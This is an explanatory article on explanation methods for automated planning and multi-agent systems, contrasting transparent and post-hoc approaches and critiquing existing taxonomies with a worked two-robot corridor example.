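# Post-hoc and transparent explanation methods for planning and multi-agent systems

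## What is being explained when a planner or a team of agents decides?

Explanation methods for planning and multi-agent systems tell people why a program, or several programs acting together, chose one course of action over another. Such systems move robots around warehouses, switch current through power grids, steer underwater vehicles and control characters in computer games. They produce sequences of actions rather than single answers, and people have to approve those sequences, work alongside the systems carrying them out, or fix the sequences when they go wrong. Transparent methods take the explanation from the structures the system used to decide, while post-hoc methods build it afterwards without following that reasoning. What there is to explain depends on how the system decides.

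### Planning models and plans

An automated planner uses a formal description of a task, called a planning model, to search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. In the classic notation, STRIPS, a task is a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) defines F as the set of facts that may hold, A as the set of actions, I as the facts that hold at the start, and G as the facts that must hold at the end. Each action has a cost, a set of preconditions, and lists of the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from I and ends in a state containing all of G, where each action's preconditions hold when it is applied. The cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan is optimal if no other plan costs less.

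Planning researchers mostly build models that leave out advice about how to search. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) quotes the planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim that models should contain "axioms, not advice". Leaving out the advice helps with explanation, because a user can argue about what the model permits without knowing anything about the search algorithm.

The following sections use one small example. Robot 1 stands at the west end of a single-lane corridor and must go east, while robot 2 stands at the east end and must go west. Crossing takes 4 minutes, and the corridor holds one robot at a time. A detour takes 9 minutes. Robot 2 carries an urgent parcel, so the team aims to minimize robot 1's arrival time plus twice robot 2's.

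In the planning model, "the corridor is free" is a fact. A robot can enter the corridor only when this fact is true. Entering makes it false, and leaving makes it true again. A sequence that puts both robots in the corridor at once is therefore not a valid plan, however quick it would be. Plain STRIPS doesn't represent time, but work on multi-agent pathfinding does. In *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) define a solution as one plan of moves and waits per agent, valid when no two plans conflict. Every action takes one time step in their classical version, but a variant on weighted graphs lets some routes take longer than others, as the corridor example requires. They also describe the two usual measures of a solution, the makespan, which is the time until the last agent arrives, and the sum of costs, which adds up all the agents' arrival times. The team cost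 in the corridor example is a sum of costs with a weight on robot 2.

| Option | Robot 1 arrives | Robot 2 arrives | Team cost | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Robot 1 detours | 9 | 4 | 17 | 9 |
| Robot 2 waits | 4 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Robot 2 detours | 4 | 9 | 22 | 9 |

The planner takes the cheapest row and makes robot 1 wait. Someone watching sees a robot stand still for four minutes, and asks why.

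### Policies and teams

A plan covers one route from start to goal, while a policy gives an action for every state the agent might be in. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. The result is often a neural network, which nobody can read as they would a plan.

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in the same environment, and what each agent knows matters a great deal. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) distinguishes central control, where each agent's action can depend on the information of all the agents, from decentralised execution, where each agent has only its own observations. In the decentralised case, the solution is a joint policy, a set of local policies that each map one agent's history of actions and observations to its next action. The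 team receives a single shared reward. Most commonly, the agents train with central information and then act without it.

The number of possible policies in a decentralised problem grows quickly. By Amato's formula, an agent with two actions, two possible observations and four time steps has 32,768 deterministic policies, and a pair of such agents has about a billion joint policies. With that many alternatives, nobody can justify a joint policy by going through them with a user.

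In the corridor example, a central planner has both robots' tasks and the weight on the parcel, so it has the full reason for robot 1's wait. If each robot instead runs its own learned policy, robot 1 may observe only that something is in the corridor. The parcel's urgency shaped its policy during training, through the shared reward, but may not be among its inputs when it stops. The questions "What information did robot 1 act on?" and "Why does this team let robot 2 through first?" then have different answers. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) points out that each policy governs only local behaviour, possibly without information about what the other agents do, so it is hard to tell from the raw record of each agent's steps which agents cooperated with each other or in what order the team finished its tasks.

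### Why a chain of decisions is harder to explain than a prediction

Research on explainable AI developed around classifiers, which take an input and return a label. As a result, most approaches explain single-shot predictions and often cannot handle decisions that involve several steps of reasoning (*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, 2025). In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) define this kind of decision-making as an agent pursuing a goal or reward through a series of related decisions over time, each of which may depend on earlier decisions, current observations or projected future states.

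Decisions are hard to explain largely because the reason for an action may lie far in the future. Fox and colleagues give an example from electricity supply, in which a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon for no purpose visible at the time. The switch was needed for the evening peak, but it had to be made early because the network would by then be too heavily loaded to reconfigure. Inspecting the state of the grid at the moment of switching would not have revealed this reason.

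The reason can also be hidden in the objective. If the two robots had equal weights, "robot 1 waits" and "robot 2 waits" would tie at 12, so only the double weight separates them. In a team, the reason may also lie with another agent, since nothing about robot 1's own task explains why it stands still. With more robots, these dependencies form longer chains. *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) collected explanations from experts who build and use multi-robot planners. Several of them reasoned in chains of events: if one robot waits, it affects a second, which affects a third. By their account, warehouse congestion often starts with one small core event, such as a robot blocking a path.

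The contrast between explaining a single prediction and explaining a sequence of decisions can be overstated. A single prediction is formally a sequence of length one, as Baier and colleagues point out. Planners also start with an advantage over neural networks, because their choices are repeatable and their programmers know the mechanism behind each one. That makes planners transparent to their programmers, but not necessarily to users. Fox and colleagues note that linear programming is thoroughly understood, yet its results are still hard to explain without appealing to authority. They also reject "Because it got me closer to the goal" as an explanation, since the person asking already assumes that much and wants information that the system has and they lack.

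### Explaining an output and explaining behaviour

Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) call the two sides of this contrast data-driven and goal-driven explanation in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, a systematic review of 62 papers. Data-driven explanation describes how the input data led a model to its output, such as which features of an image were responsible for its label. In goal-driven explanation, an agent or robot explains its behaviour to a lay user. This is needed partly because people who aren't given an explanation attribute beliefs and intentions to the machine and make up their own explanation, which may be wrong. For example, a bystander who sees robot 1 stop may well decide that it has broken down.

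The two kinds of explanation differ more in the question they answer than in the kind of machine they explain, so the labels are slightly misleading. Anjomshoae and colleagues counted agents that learn from data as goal-driven, and the same learned policy can receive either kind of explanation. Feature attribution, which scores each input by its influence on the output, might show that the "corridor occupied" signal drove robot 1's choice. That is accurate, but Baier and colleagues object that such scores do not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent expects to deal with what follows.

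Behaviour is one of several things that may need explaining. Baier and colleagues list the sequence of decisions, the algorithm that produced it and the environment as the system represents it. Which of these to explain depends partly on the listener. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) distinguish end users from the people who write the planning model and the people who write the algorithm. They hold that end users mostly want explanations in terms of the model, whatever algorithm found the plan.

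Brandao and colleagues heard from their experts that most real multi-robot problems are too large for optimal planners, so companies use fast ones that find decent solutions. The true reason for a wait is then often in the algorithm, such as an arbitrary priority order or a discarded search branch. If such a planner had made robot 2 wait, at a cost of 20, nothing in the model could have justified the choice. Explaining a plan through the model works cleanly when the plan is the best one the model allows.

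### What people ask

Fox and colleagues listed questions that an explainable planner should be able to answer, and later work on explainable planning has often started from their list. The table below shortens their wording slightly and applies each question to the corridor in the right-hand column.

| Question | What would count as an answer | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The later action that this one makes possible, or a comparison with what the user would have done | Why does robot 1 wait? |
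| Why didn't you do something else? | A flaw in a plan that uses the alternative, or proof that it is no better | Why doesn't robot 2 wait? That costs 20 against 16. |
| Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | A comparison on a stated measure | Why not send robot 1 round? That costs 17 against 16. |
| Why can't you do that? | The unmet precondition, or proof that no plan exists | Why can't both arrive in 4 minutes? The corridor holds one robot. |
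| Why do I need to replan now? | The fact that the rest of the plan relied on and that no longer holds | Robot 2 has stalled inside, so the corridor will not be free at minute 4. |
| Why do I not need to replan now? | Why a visible deviation does no harm | Robot 2 is a minute late, but robot 1 still arrives by minute 9, no later than by the detour. |

Some of these questions are much harder to answer than they look. Planners are poor at proving that no plan exists, and turning an exhaustive search into a short argument is harder still. Answering the question about replanning can require looking far ahead in the plan. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, an underwater vehicle observed at time 215 of its mission that two waypoints were not connected. Nothing had gone wrong yet, but an action due at time 401 needed that connection. The answer to the efficiency question depends on the measure.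 A user who judges plans by makespan will find the corridor plan no better than making robot 2 wait, since both finish in 8 minutes. Fox and colleagues accept "we were measuring different things" as a valid answer, provided the planner's choice is better on the planner's own measure.

In *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) identify contrastive questions, of the form "why this rather than that?", as the most common. They distinguish these from requests to describe how a plan works, which earlier research on plan explanation had mostly addressed. A user who has been told exactly what each step of a plan contributes may still wonder why the planner did not propose a different plan.

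The list came from planning researchers, and users might have written a different one. Brandao and colleagues interviewed four experts in multi-robot planning and gave a questionnaire to ten. The experts asked the corridor question almost word for word ("why did agents X wait for that other agent here?"), but they also asked questions that are not on Fox and colleagues' list, such as why the same agent gets precedence in problem after problem, why an area is always congested, and why they need a given number of agents. They disliked sample explanations that dealt with a single pair of robots, and wanted to know about every agent the decision affected. All of them were specialists, so their answers are not evidence of what the warehouse engineer would want explained.

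*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that showed 100 lay users short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions from them. The largest categories were plain details of execution (21.4%), what the robot can do (12.6%) and how well it performed (10.7%). Participants also rated how important each of their own questions was to them. Questions about hypothetical difficulties and about how the robot makes sure it acts correctly received the highest ratings, while why-questions had the second-lowest average of the 12 categories.

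This finding is a concern for research organised around "why" questions, though perhaps not a serious one. The videos came from public robot demonstrations, and only a few of the written scenarios reported failures, so participants seldom had a stake in a decision they disagreed with, unlike an operator whose robot has stopped in front of a corridor. Still, the finding suggests that a planner able to answer only contrastive questions would leave out much of what people want to know.

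The operator's question, "Why does robot 1 wait?", is ambiguous because it leaves out the foil, the alternative the operator has in mind. Chakraborti and colleagues treat a bare "why this plan?" as a comparison with all other plans, which is logically neat but doesn't help much in choosing what to say. If the operator means "why not robot 2?", the answer is the urgent parcel. If the operator expected robot 1 to drive straight in, the answer is that the corridor holds only one robot. If the foil is the detour, the parcel is irrelevant, because robot 2 arrives at minute 4 either way. Robot 1 waits because that gets it across one minute sooner than the detour would. If the detour took seven minutes, the planner would have chosen it.

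## How are explanation methods classified, and does the classification hold?

A program could read the answer "the detour takes a minute longer" from the planner's own cost calculation, or it could watch a few hundred of robot 1's decisions and infer that the robot waits whenever waiting is quicker. The program might work in any building, or only in the one with this corridor. *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023) sorts explanation methods by both differences. Nearly every method in the review has one label for transparency and another for its dependence on a domain, meaning a particular task or environment.

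### What the four labels mean

Sado and colleagues define a transparent explanation as one that shows every step of the reasoning, and a post-hoc explanation as one that need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. Techniques can also be domain-agnostic, meaning they work across agents and environments, or domain-specific, meaning they rely too heavily on knowledge of one agent's world to be used for other agents in other environments.

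"Transparent" is ambiguous because it sometimes describes the agent rather than the explanation. Sado and colleagues also define transparency as whether people can observe an agent's workings, from sensory input to final decision, in a form they can interpret. But an agent can be transparent in this sense and still give an uninformative explanation. For example, the warehouse planner might write its full cost table to a file that any engineer can open, while a screen beside the corridor shows only "Please stand by" whenever a robot stops. Since the labels are meant to classify explanation methods, the test has to be whether the explanation comes from the system's own workings.

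"Post-hoc" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to when an explanation is produced or to where it comes from. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes an earlier taxonomy by Puiutta and Veith in which post-hoc explanations come after the agent has finished learning. Chakraborti and colleagues similarly remark that most work on explaining plans is "after-the-fact", because the planner already has its plan. The meaning based on source is more useful, because nearly every explanation is post-hoc if the term refers to timing. Even a program that looks up robot 1's goal in a log runs after the decision, although the logged goal is the one the robot acted on.

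### How much a person must be able to follow

"Transparent" also leaves open how much of a system a person has to grasp. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three standards that researchers had been running together:

- **Simulatability.** A person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability.** Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
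- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand the learning algorithm, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

Lipton wrote about supervised learning and left reinforcement learning aside, but the standards apply to planners easily enough. The four options for the corridor meet all of them. Anyone can recompute the costs, every number is an arrival time or a weight, and choosing the lowest of four totals obviously finds the best option. Ten robots queuing for the corridor could pass in 3,628,800 different orders. Every number would still have a plain meaning, and an exhaustive search would still provably find the lowest-cost order, but nobody could check it by hand.

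Simulatability therefore depends partly on a model's size. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his three standards and limits the depth of its trees to address this problem. Lipton also distinguished a tree's total size from the length of the path behind a single decision. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no tests can have 1,024 endpoints, but each decision passes through only ten tests. If robot 1 ran such a tree, an engineer could easily see why it waited this time but still have little idea of when it waits in general.

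Some later work treats the three standards as a hierarchy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), for example, treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. A policy with three weights is simulatable because a person could compute its output on paper. But if its inputs are unlabelled sensor codes and its training procedure came with no guarantees, that person could do so without knowing what any of the inputs meant or whether retraining would produce the same policy. It therefore matters which standard someone means when they call a system transparent, and Lipton asked that every claim about interpretability be tied to a specific definition.

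In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) argue that modern symbolic systems can hardly count as explainable merely because they are symbolic. They recall that the earliest expert systems explained themselves by printing the inference rules they had used. These traces were accurate but left out the system's general goals and its strategy for solving the problem. They also point to constraint programming, in which a solver looks for values that satisfy a list of stated requirements. The requirements are readable, but how the solver reached its answer is hard to explain.

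Lipton had some sympathy for post-hoc explanation. It lets people keep an accurate but opaque model, and it is the only kind of explanation humans give, since we may make decisions by one process and explain them by quite another. But he worried that methods tuned to please their audience may produce plausible but misleading reasons. He compared them to admissions offices that attribute their decisions to "leadership" or "originality", reasons that often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

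### Fourteen entries

The table gives the labels that Sado and colleagues assign in their published review. The short descriptions only identify the methods.

| Entry | What it does | Transparency | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-driven autonomy | An agent notices that events differ from its plan and works out why | Transparent | Agnostic |
| Meta-AQUA | An agent explains its own failed expectations and sets itself new goals | Transparent | Agnostic |
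| Proactive explanation | An agent explains an action before it surprises a teammate | Transparent | Agnostic |
| Explainable BDI agents | A program selects from the agent's logged beliefs and goals | Transparent | Specific |
| SAT | An interface shows an operator the agent's state, reasoning and predictions | Transparent | Specific |
| Debrief | A program replays a decision under altered circumstances | Transparent | Specific |
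| CREATIVE | A robot answers set questions from stored facts about tools it has learned to make | Transparent | Specific |
| KAGR | A program records the knowledge, actions, goals and relations of each agent in a team | Post-hoc | Agnostic |
| Explainable game characters | Characters in a video game give reasons for what they do | Post-hoc | Agnostic |
| Rationale generation | A network trained on players' commentary produces plausible reasons | Post-hoc | Agnostic |
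| Explainable reinforcement learning | A family of methods for agents trained by reward | Post-hoc | Agnostic |
| Policy explanation | A program describes in words when a controller takes an action | Post-hoc | Agnostic |
| Explainable plan models | Three systems that explain or compare plans | Both | Agnostic |
| PeCoX | One part explains what the agent perceives, another explains its choices | None | Agnostic |

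Two entries, each containing more than one method, don't fit the transparency labels. PeCoX's perceptual part uses only a learned model's inputs, outputs and later feedback, so it is clearly post-hoc. Its other part selects goals and beliefs much as a BDI explanation does, and the review labels BDI explanations transparent.

The plan models are harder to classify. One of the three systems, refinement-based planning, keeps an explicit record of the search and can go back through it, so "transparent" suits it well. Another, the XAI-Plan system of Borgo and colleagues, lets the user try a different action and compares the resulting plan with the original. In the corridor example, when the operator asks about the detour, the planner calculates a plan cost of 17, against 16 for the original. Both numbers come from the model the planner used to decide, so the explanation is transparent. But the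 search may never have included the detour, so the comparison doesn't follow the planner's reasoning, and the explanation is also post-hoc. Both labels can apply because "transparent" concerns the structures a system uses, while "post-hoc" concerns the process by which it used them.

### Where the labels go wrong

No entry in the table is both post-hoc and domain-specific. This gap seems to go back to the review's first version, a preprint titled *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*. In it, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2020) wrote that techniques are "either domain-specific, agnostic or post-hoc", treating the three as alternatives, and added that post-hoc techniques are domain-independent. Under that classification, a post-hoc method could not be domain-specific.

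The preprint's summary table already used separate columns for transparency and domain-dependence, though, and it contained one such method, explanation-based generalization, in which a program works out why a single training example fits a concept and generalises from that. The example isn't convincing, because the method needs knowledge of its domain but the procedure transfers to others. The preprint's discussion of it even cites Mooney and Bennett's 1986 paper *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer*. The published review improves on the preprint by dropping the entry and presenting transparency and domain-dependence as two separate distinctions, but it leaves the fourth combination empty without comment.

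The confusion in the preprint is easy to understand because the two sets of labels nearly coincided. All six entries labelled purely transparent were domain-specific, and six of the seven labelled purely post-hoc were domain-agnostic. By 2023, Sado and colleagues had relabelled goal-driven autonomy and Meta-AQUA from domain-specific to domain-agnostic and had given proactive explanation its first labels, which made three of the seven transparent entries domain-agnostic. The change makes sense for goal-driven autonomy, since even the preprint described that entry's main system as domain-independent.

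The surrounding text doesn't match the new labels. Sado and colleagues call an agent deliberative if it has an internal model of its environment and a planner, and they conclude that most approaches for such agents are domain-dependent and over-fitted to a particular situation. Yet they label six of their ten deliberative entries domain-agnostic. The preprint labelled seven of eleven domain-specific, which would have supported the conclusion, so the conclusion probably dates from an earlier draft. It could still be defended if the labels describe algorithms and the conclusion describes their implementations. Meta-AQUA, for example, ran in a single simulated cave with a monster and a pot of gold. But by that standard nearly every entry would be domain-specific, including the post-hoc ones.

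A larger problem is that similar methods get different labels. Sado and colleagues call SAT domain-specific because fitting it to each application takes considerable effort. Rationale generation also takes considerable effort for each application, since it needs recorded commentary from people doing the task, yet it is labelled "agnostic". The system in the review learned from people playing Frogger, an arcade game about crossing a road. Explainable BDI agents are classed as transparent because they keep a log of mental states and select from it on request. The entry for "explainable game characters" is classed as post-hoc, although one of its systems, a training simulation by Van Lent and colleagues, also keeps a log of what the characters' software did and answers questions from it afterwards.

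Debrief is the most instructive example of a method that doesn't fit the classification. It replays a decision with some circumstances changed to find out which ones mattered. It filters out the individual rules the agent applied and doesn't need a complete trace of them. The definition of a transparent method requires every step of the reasoning, so Debrief can hardly be one and belongs with the post-hoc methods. If its domain label is right, Debrief fills the empty combination of method type and domain.

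This does not make Debrief unfaithful. If someone replays the corridor decision with the urgent parcel on robot 1 instead of robot 2, the planner makes robot 2 wait because that gives the lower objective value, 16 against 20. This is good evidence that the parcel determined which robot waited. A log entry reading "goal: reach the east end" comes straight from robot 1's working memory but doesn't show why the robot is standing still. Reading an explanation from the system guarantees that the system contained what the explanation mentions, but not that the explanation includes what mattered to the decision.

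The entries also differ in what they explain. In goal-driven autonomy and Meta-AQUA, the agent mostly explains surprising events in the world to itself so that it can choose a new goal. If robot 1 finds the corridor still occupied at minute 4 and infers that robot 2 has stalled, it has explained why robot 2 is not at the west end, but its own decision to keep waiting would need a further explanation.

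### The two distinctions are independent

The four combinations are all possible for a single decision. Each program in the table below explains why robot 1 waits.

| | Works in any environment | Works only for this corridor |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent** | A routine that reads the cost of each option from the planner's model, whatever the task | A sign wired to the planner's "corridor is free" fact, which lights up with "Waiting for an oncoming robot" |
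| **Post-hoc** | A decision tree fitted to any robot's recorded decisions | A network trained on warehouse staff's comments about videos of this corridor, which says "I'm letting the urgent parcel through" |

The sign displays a fact the planner uses, but it is useless in a warehouse without a corridor. The network's explanation about the parcel may be correct, but it would be the same if the planner had no information about parcels, as long as staff tended to assume it was true. Lipton discusses a similar real system, by Krening and colleagues, in which one model learns to act and another learns to produce the explanations that human players gave. He points out that its explanations may be plausible without describing the agent's decisions faithfully. Such a system is post-hoc, and once trained it is tied to the game its players were describing. The same is true of the Frogger system, which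 would need a newly trained explainer for another game, although the training procedure could be reused.

The labels probably lined up so neatly in 2020 because of how people built agents at the time. An explanation can be read directly from an agent that has readable goals and rules, which somebody usually wrote by hand for one task. A learned policy contains no such goals or rules, so a method for explaining it has to work from outside, and such methods often depend little on the task. We can infer little from this pattern about how much work an explanation requires. Explaining a BDI agent from its hand-written goals and plans takes little extra work because the agent needs them to act at all, whereas a Frogger agent learns to play without human commentary, so somebody has to collect the commentary solely for the explanation.

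### Three questions in place of two labels

The definition of "domain-specific" also fails to distinguish dependence on the agent from dependence on the environment. In the preprint, Sado and colleagues headed the BDI and SAT entries "model specific" but listed both as "domain-specific" in the summary table. An explanation method can easily depend on the agent without depending on the environment. For example, a BDI explanation suits a BDI agent in a warehouse or a fire drill, but is no use for a neural network in any environment.

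Separating the agent from the environment, and keeping the distinction about source, gives three questions to ask of any method:

1. Is the explanation read off the system or reconstructed, and from what?
2. What access to the system does the method need?
3. What must people supply for each new domain, beyond what the system needs in order to act?

The table gives the answers for eight methods, six of which have already appeared. The other two come from the review's entry on reinforcement learning. In reward decomposition, by Juozapaitis and colleagues, the agent learns a separate value for each named type of reward and compares actions type by type. Madumal and colleagues explain an agent with a causal model, which represents how the variables of a task affect one another.

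| Method | Read off or reconstructed? | Access | Extra material for each domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable BDI agents | Read off logged beliefs and goals | The agent's internal state | Little |
| Refinement-based planning | Read off the record of the search | The planner's search | Little |
| XAI-Plan | Costs read off the model, comparison reconstructed by planning again | The planning model and a planner | Little |
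| Reward decomposition | Read off the agent's values | The reward and the training process | A division of the reward into named types |
| Debrief | Reconstructed by replaying the decision | The ability to run the agent again | A way to recreate and vary the situation |
| Causal model | Reconstructed with a model fitted during training | The agent's states and actions | The structure of the causal model |
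| Policy explanation | Reconstructed from recorded runs | Records of the controller at work | Descriptive terms, each with a test for when it applies |
| Rationale generation | Reconstructed from human commentary | The agent's states and actions | Commentary from people doing the same task |

The review labels all explainable reinforcement learning "post-hoc", but that label seems not to fit reward decomposition, where the agent chooses by the same values that the explanation reports. In the corridor example, the values could be robot 1's minutes and robot 2's minutes counted double. Letting robot 1 go first would reduce the first value by 4 and increase the second by 8, and a learned agent that compares those totals can give the same numbers as its explanation. The method requires someone to divide the reward into meaningful types beforehand. For a simulated lunar lander, Juozapaitis and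 colleagues used types such as a crash penalty, a landing bonus and the fuel cost of the main engine.

The answers about access matter most when the operator doesn't own the software. A warehouse that leases its robots may get only records of where they went, so it can't use methods that read the robots' internal state or replay decisions by running the agent again. Of the methods in the table, only those that work from recorded states and actions remain, and even those need records of what the robot sensed as well as where it drove.

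The last column shows why "domain-agnostic" is a weaker claim than it sounds. Sado and colleagues note that the causal model has to be given in advance, yet the entry containing this method is labelled domain-independent. The algorithm is the same everywhere, but someone has to specify what causes what in each new game or building. If they leave out the parcel, no explanation will include it.

These questions don't produce tidy categories, which is a drawback in a review that has to arrange dozens of systems. "Little" in the last column also understates the effort involved, since a planning model takes substantial work to build, even if the planner needed it anyway. None of the three questions concerns the listener, who decides whether an explanation is any good.

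### Sorting by listener, target and question

Chakraborti and colleagues classify explanations of plans by whether they draw on the algorithm, the planning model or the plan itself. For model-based explanations, they ask why the user doesn't already accept the plan. They write a planning algorithm as a function 𝔸 that takes a problem Π and a required property τ, such as optimality, and returns a plan π. An explanation should let the user redo this computation and confirm either that 𝔸 doesn't return the foil π′ or that π′ is no better than π.

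A user can fail to get from Π to π for two reasons. They may have the right problem but too little computing power to solve it, in which case the explanation has to help with the inference. Or they may have a different problem in mind, which the explanation has to correct. In the corridor, an operator who knows every travel time and the weight on the parcel but hasn't added up the costs needs to see the totals. An operator who thinks the robots count equally will calculate a tie at 12 and needs to be told about the parcel, because more arithmetic won't help.

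This makes the scheme useful for deciding what to explain to whom. Chakraborti and colleagues assign explanations of the algorithm to the people who write algorithms, help with inference to end users and the people who write planning models, and corrections to the user's model to end users alone. However, the categories overlap. Their summary lists reward decomposition as both an explanation of the algorithm and help with inference, and it lists a method that extracts finite-state machines from neural networks as an explanation of both the algorithm and the plan. The scheme also does not indicate how much work a new domain requires.

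Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and found no agreed taxonomy among earlier surveys. He proposed one that classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it. A method can explain the agent's whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a single action. The "how" includes whether the method is transparent, which he calls intrinsic, or post-hoc. It also includes whether the method is model-specific and needs one type of policy, or model-agnostic and treats the agent as a black box.

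The scheme helps readers find a method once they know what they want explained. It also separates readable policies that the agent acts on directly (54 works in Saulières's count) from readable surrogates fitted to opaque policies (34 works). The first figure slightly overstates the interest in explanation, because it includes 20 works on hierarchical policies, of which only 12 focus on making the policy interpretable. Decision trees appear 10 times in the first group and 17 times in the second, and a reader can't tell from a printed tree whether it is the policy itself or an imitation. For multi-agent systems, the scheme doesn't cover questions about a joint policy, such as "Why does this team let robot 2 through first?", because all three of its targets belong to a single agent.

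Čyras and colleagues classify explanations by the kind of question they answer. Attributive explanations answer "why this?", contrastive ones answer "why not that?" or "what if?", and actionable ones answer "how can I get a better outcome?". In their running example, four software agents work in turn to keep delays in a telephone network below 25 milliseconds. A learned model predicts that delays will rise, a rule-based agent finds the cause, a constraint solver looks for a new configuration, and a planner works out how to put it in place. Explaining the prediction requires a list of the features that contributed most, while the cause can be explained by the facts and rules that establish it. If the solver fails, the engineers need to know which constraints conflict and which one to relax. No single label could describe the explanation of the whole chain, since part of it comes from a learned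 model and part from explicit rules.

Čyras and colleagues found that explanations in symbolic AI are mostly attributive or contrastive and seldom actionable. But a contrastive explanation can also be nearly actionable. In the corridor example, an operator who can move the shelving can infer from "The detour would take a minute longer than waiting" that shortening the detour by more than a minute will stop the planner from making robot 1 wait.

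## How can a planner justify a plan from its own model?

A planner's model records what each action requires and what it changes. A program can use this record to work out the purpose of each step in a finished plan. It can also run the planner again with the user's alternative as a constraint and compare the two plans. Neither method needs information about how the planner searched, so both are easy to add to existing planners, but they cannot explain the search itself.

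### What each step is for

A causal link connects two actions in a plan when the earlier action makes a fact true, the later action has that fact as a precondition, and nothing in between makes it false. The simplest justification of an action lists its causal links to show that it supplies something a later action or the goal requires. In the corridor example, robot 2 makes "the corridor is free" true when it leaves at minute 4. Robot 1 can enter only once that fact is true, and it has to cross the corridor to reach the east end. So a program can answer "Why does robot 1 wait?" with "It can enter only when the corridor is free, and robot 2 leaves at minute 4."

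*Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020) sets out such answers as arguments with explicit premises, which the user can question. The justification for an action has three premises: its preconditions hold now, executing it leads to a certain next state, and a goal holds in that state. In the paper's example, a planner has to turn a tower of four blocks into two towers of two. It can justify lifting off the top block because nothing is on that block, the lift puts the block on the table, and the goal requires the block to be there. These premises are enough because the lift immediately achieves part of the goal. Robot 1's wait achieves no part of the goal by itself, so its justification has to follow the links through the crossing that comes after it.

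Every valid plan has causal links, so they can't explain why the planner chose one valid plan over another. If the planner had made robot 2 wait, at a cost of 20, the links would be the same with the robots swapped, and the explanation would sound just as convincing.

A planner can even create causal links that serve no purpose. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, describe a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver two pallets, and a robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload there. The best plan takes about 20 minutes. When they required Tom to set up shelf 4, which neither delivery needs, the planner added the step but didn't use it. They then required a causal chain from that step to a goal. In the resulting 29-minute plan, Tom carries a pallet to shelf 4, puts it down, picks it up again and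 takes it to its destination. Setting up the shelf is now necessary because Tom couldn't unload there otherwise. But the plan would still work if the setup, unloading and reloading were all removed together, which checking each action separately doesn't reveal.

### Turning a question into a constraint

Judging whether a step is worth including requires looking at plans that omit it. The XAI-Plan system of Borgo and colleagues does this one action at a time. The user picks an action in the plan, the system lists the other actions that were possible at that point, and the planner makes a new plan with the one the user prefers.

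The way a planner adds a user's suggested action to a plan affects the result. In one example, two trucks deliver two packages, and a user who wants to keep a truck in reserve asks the planner to load the first package into the truck that already holds the second. When the planner started over with that action as a requirement, it swapped the packages and still used both trucks. When it replanned from the moment of loading, it used one. But in a variant where one driver starts far away, the plan still had that driver walk to the truck before it left, although a driver already there could have taken it. The deliveries took 186 time units. Planning the parts before and after the loading separately reduced this to 104. The user wanted to know about using only one truck, and requiring a single action didn't fully express that question.

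Krarup and colleagues generalised the approach to constraints on which actions appear, in what order and when. Their method has four steps:

1. The user's question becomes a constraint φ that the original plan violates.
2. A program compiles φ into the planning model Π, which gives a restricted model Π × φ. Every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for Π, and satisfies φ.
3. The same planner solves the restricted model.
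4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model, and an interface shows the two plans side by side with their costs and differences.

The compilation enforces a constraint by adding facts used only for that purpose. To force an action into the plan, the program adds a fact such as "robot 1 has taken the detour", makes it an effect of that action, and adds it to the goals. To forbid an action, it adds a fact that is true at the start and must be true at the end, and makes the action delete it. To restrict an action to certain times, it adds a precondition that holds only between those times. The result is another planning problem, so the planner needs no modification.

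The table applies this to the corridor, where the original plan costs 16.

| Question | Constraint | Best plan that satisfies it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why doesn't robot 1 go straight in? | Robot 1 enters at minute 0 | Robot 2 waits | 20 |
| Why not send robot 2 round, then? | Robot 1 enters at minute 0 and robot 2 takes the detour | Robot 2 takes the detour | 22 |
| Why doesn't robot 1 take the detour? | Robot 1 takes the detour | Robot 2 crosses at once | 17 |
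| Why does robot 1 wait at all? | Robot 1 doesn't wait | Robot 1 takes the detour | 17 |

The method lets the user refine a question after seeing an answer, as the second question does by adding a constraint to the first. The last question doesn't specify a foil, so the planner uses the most efficient alternative, which may not be the one the operator had in mind.

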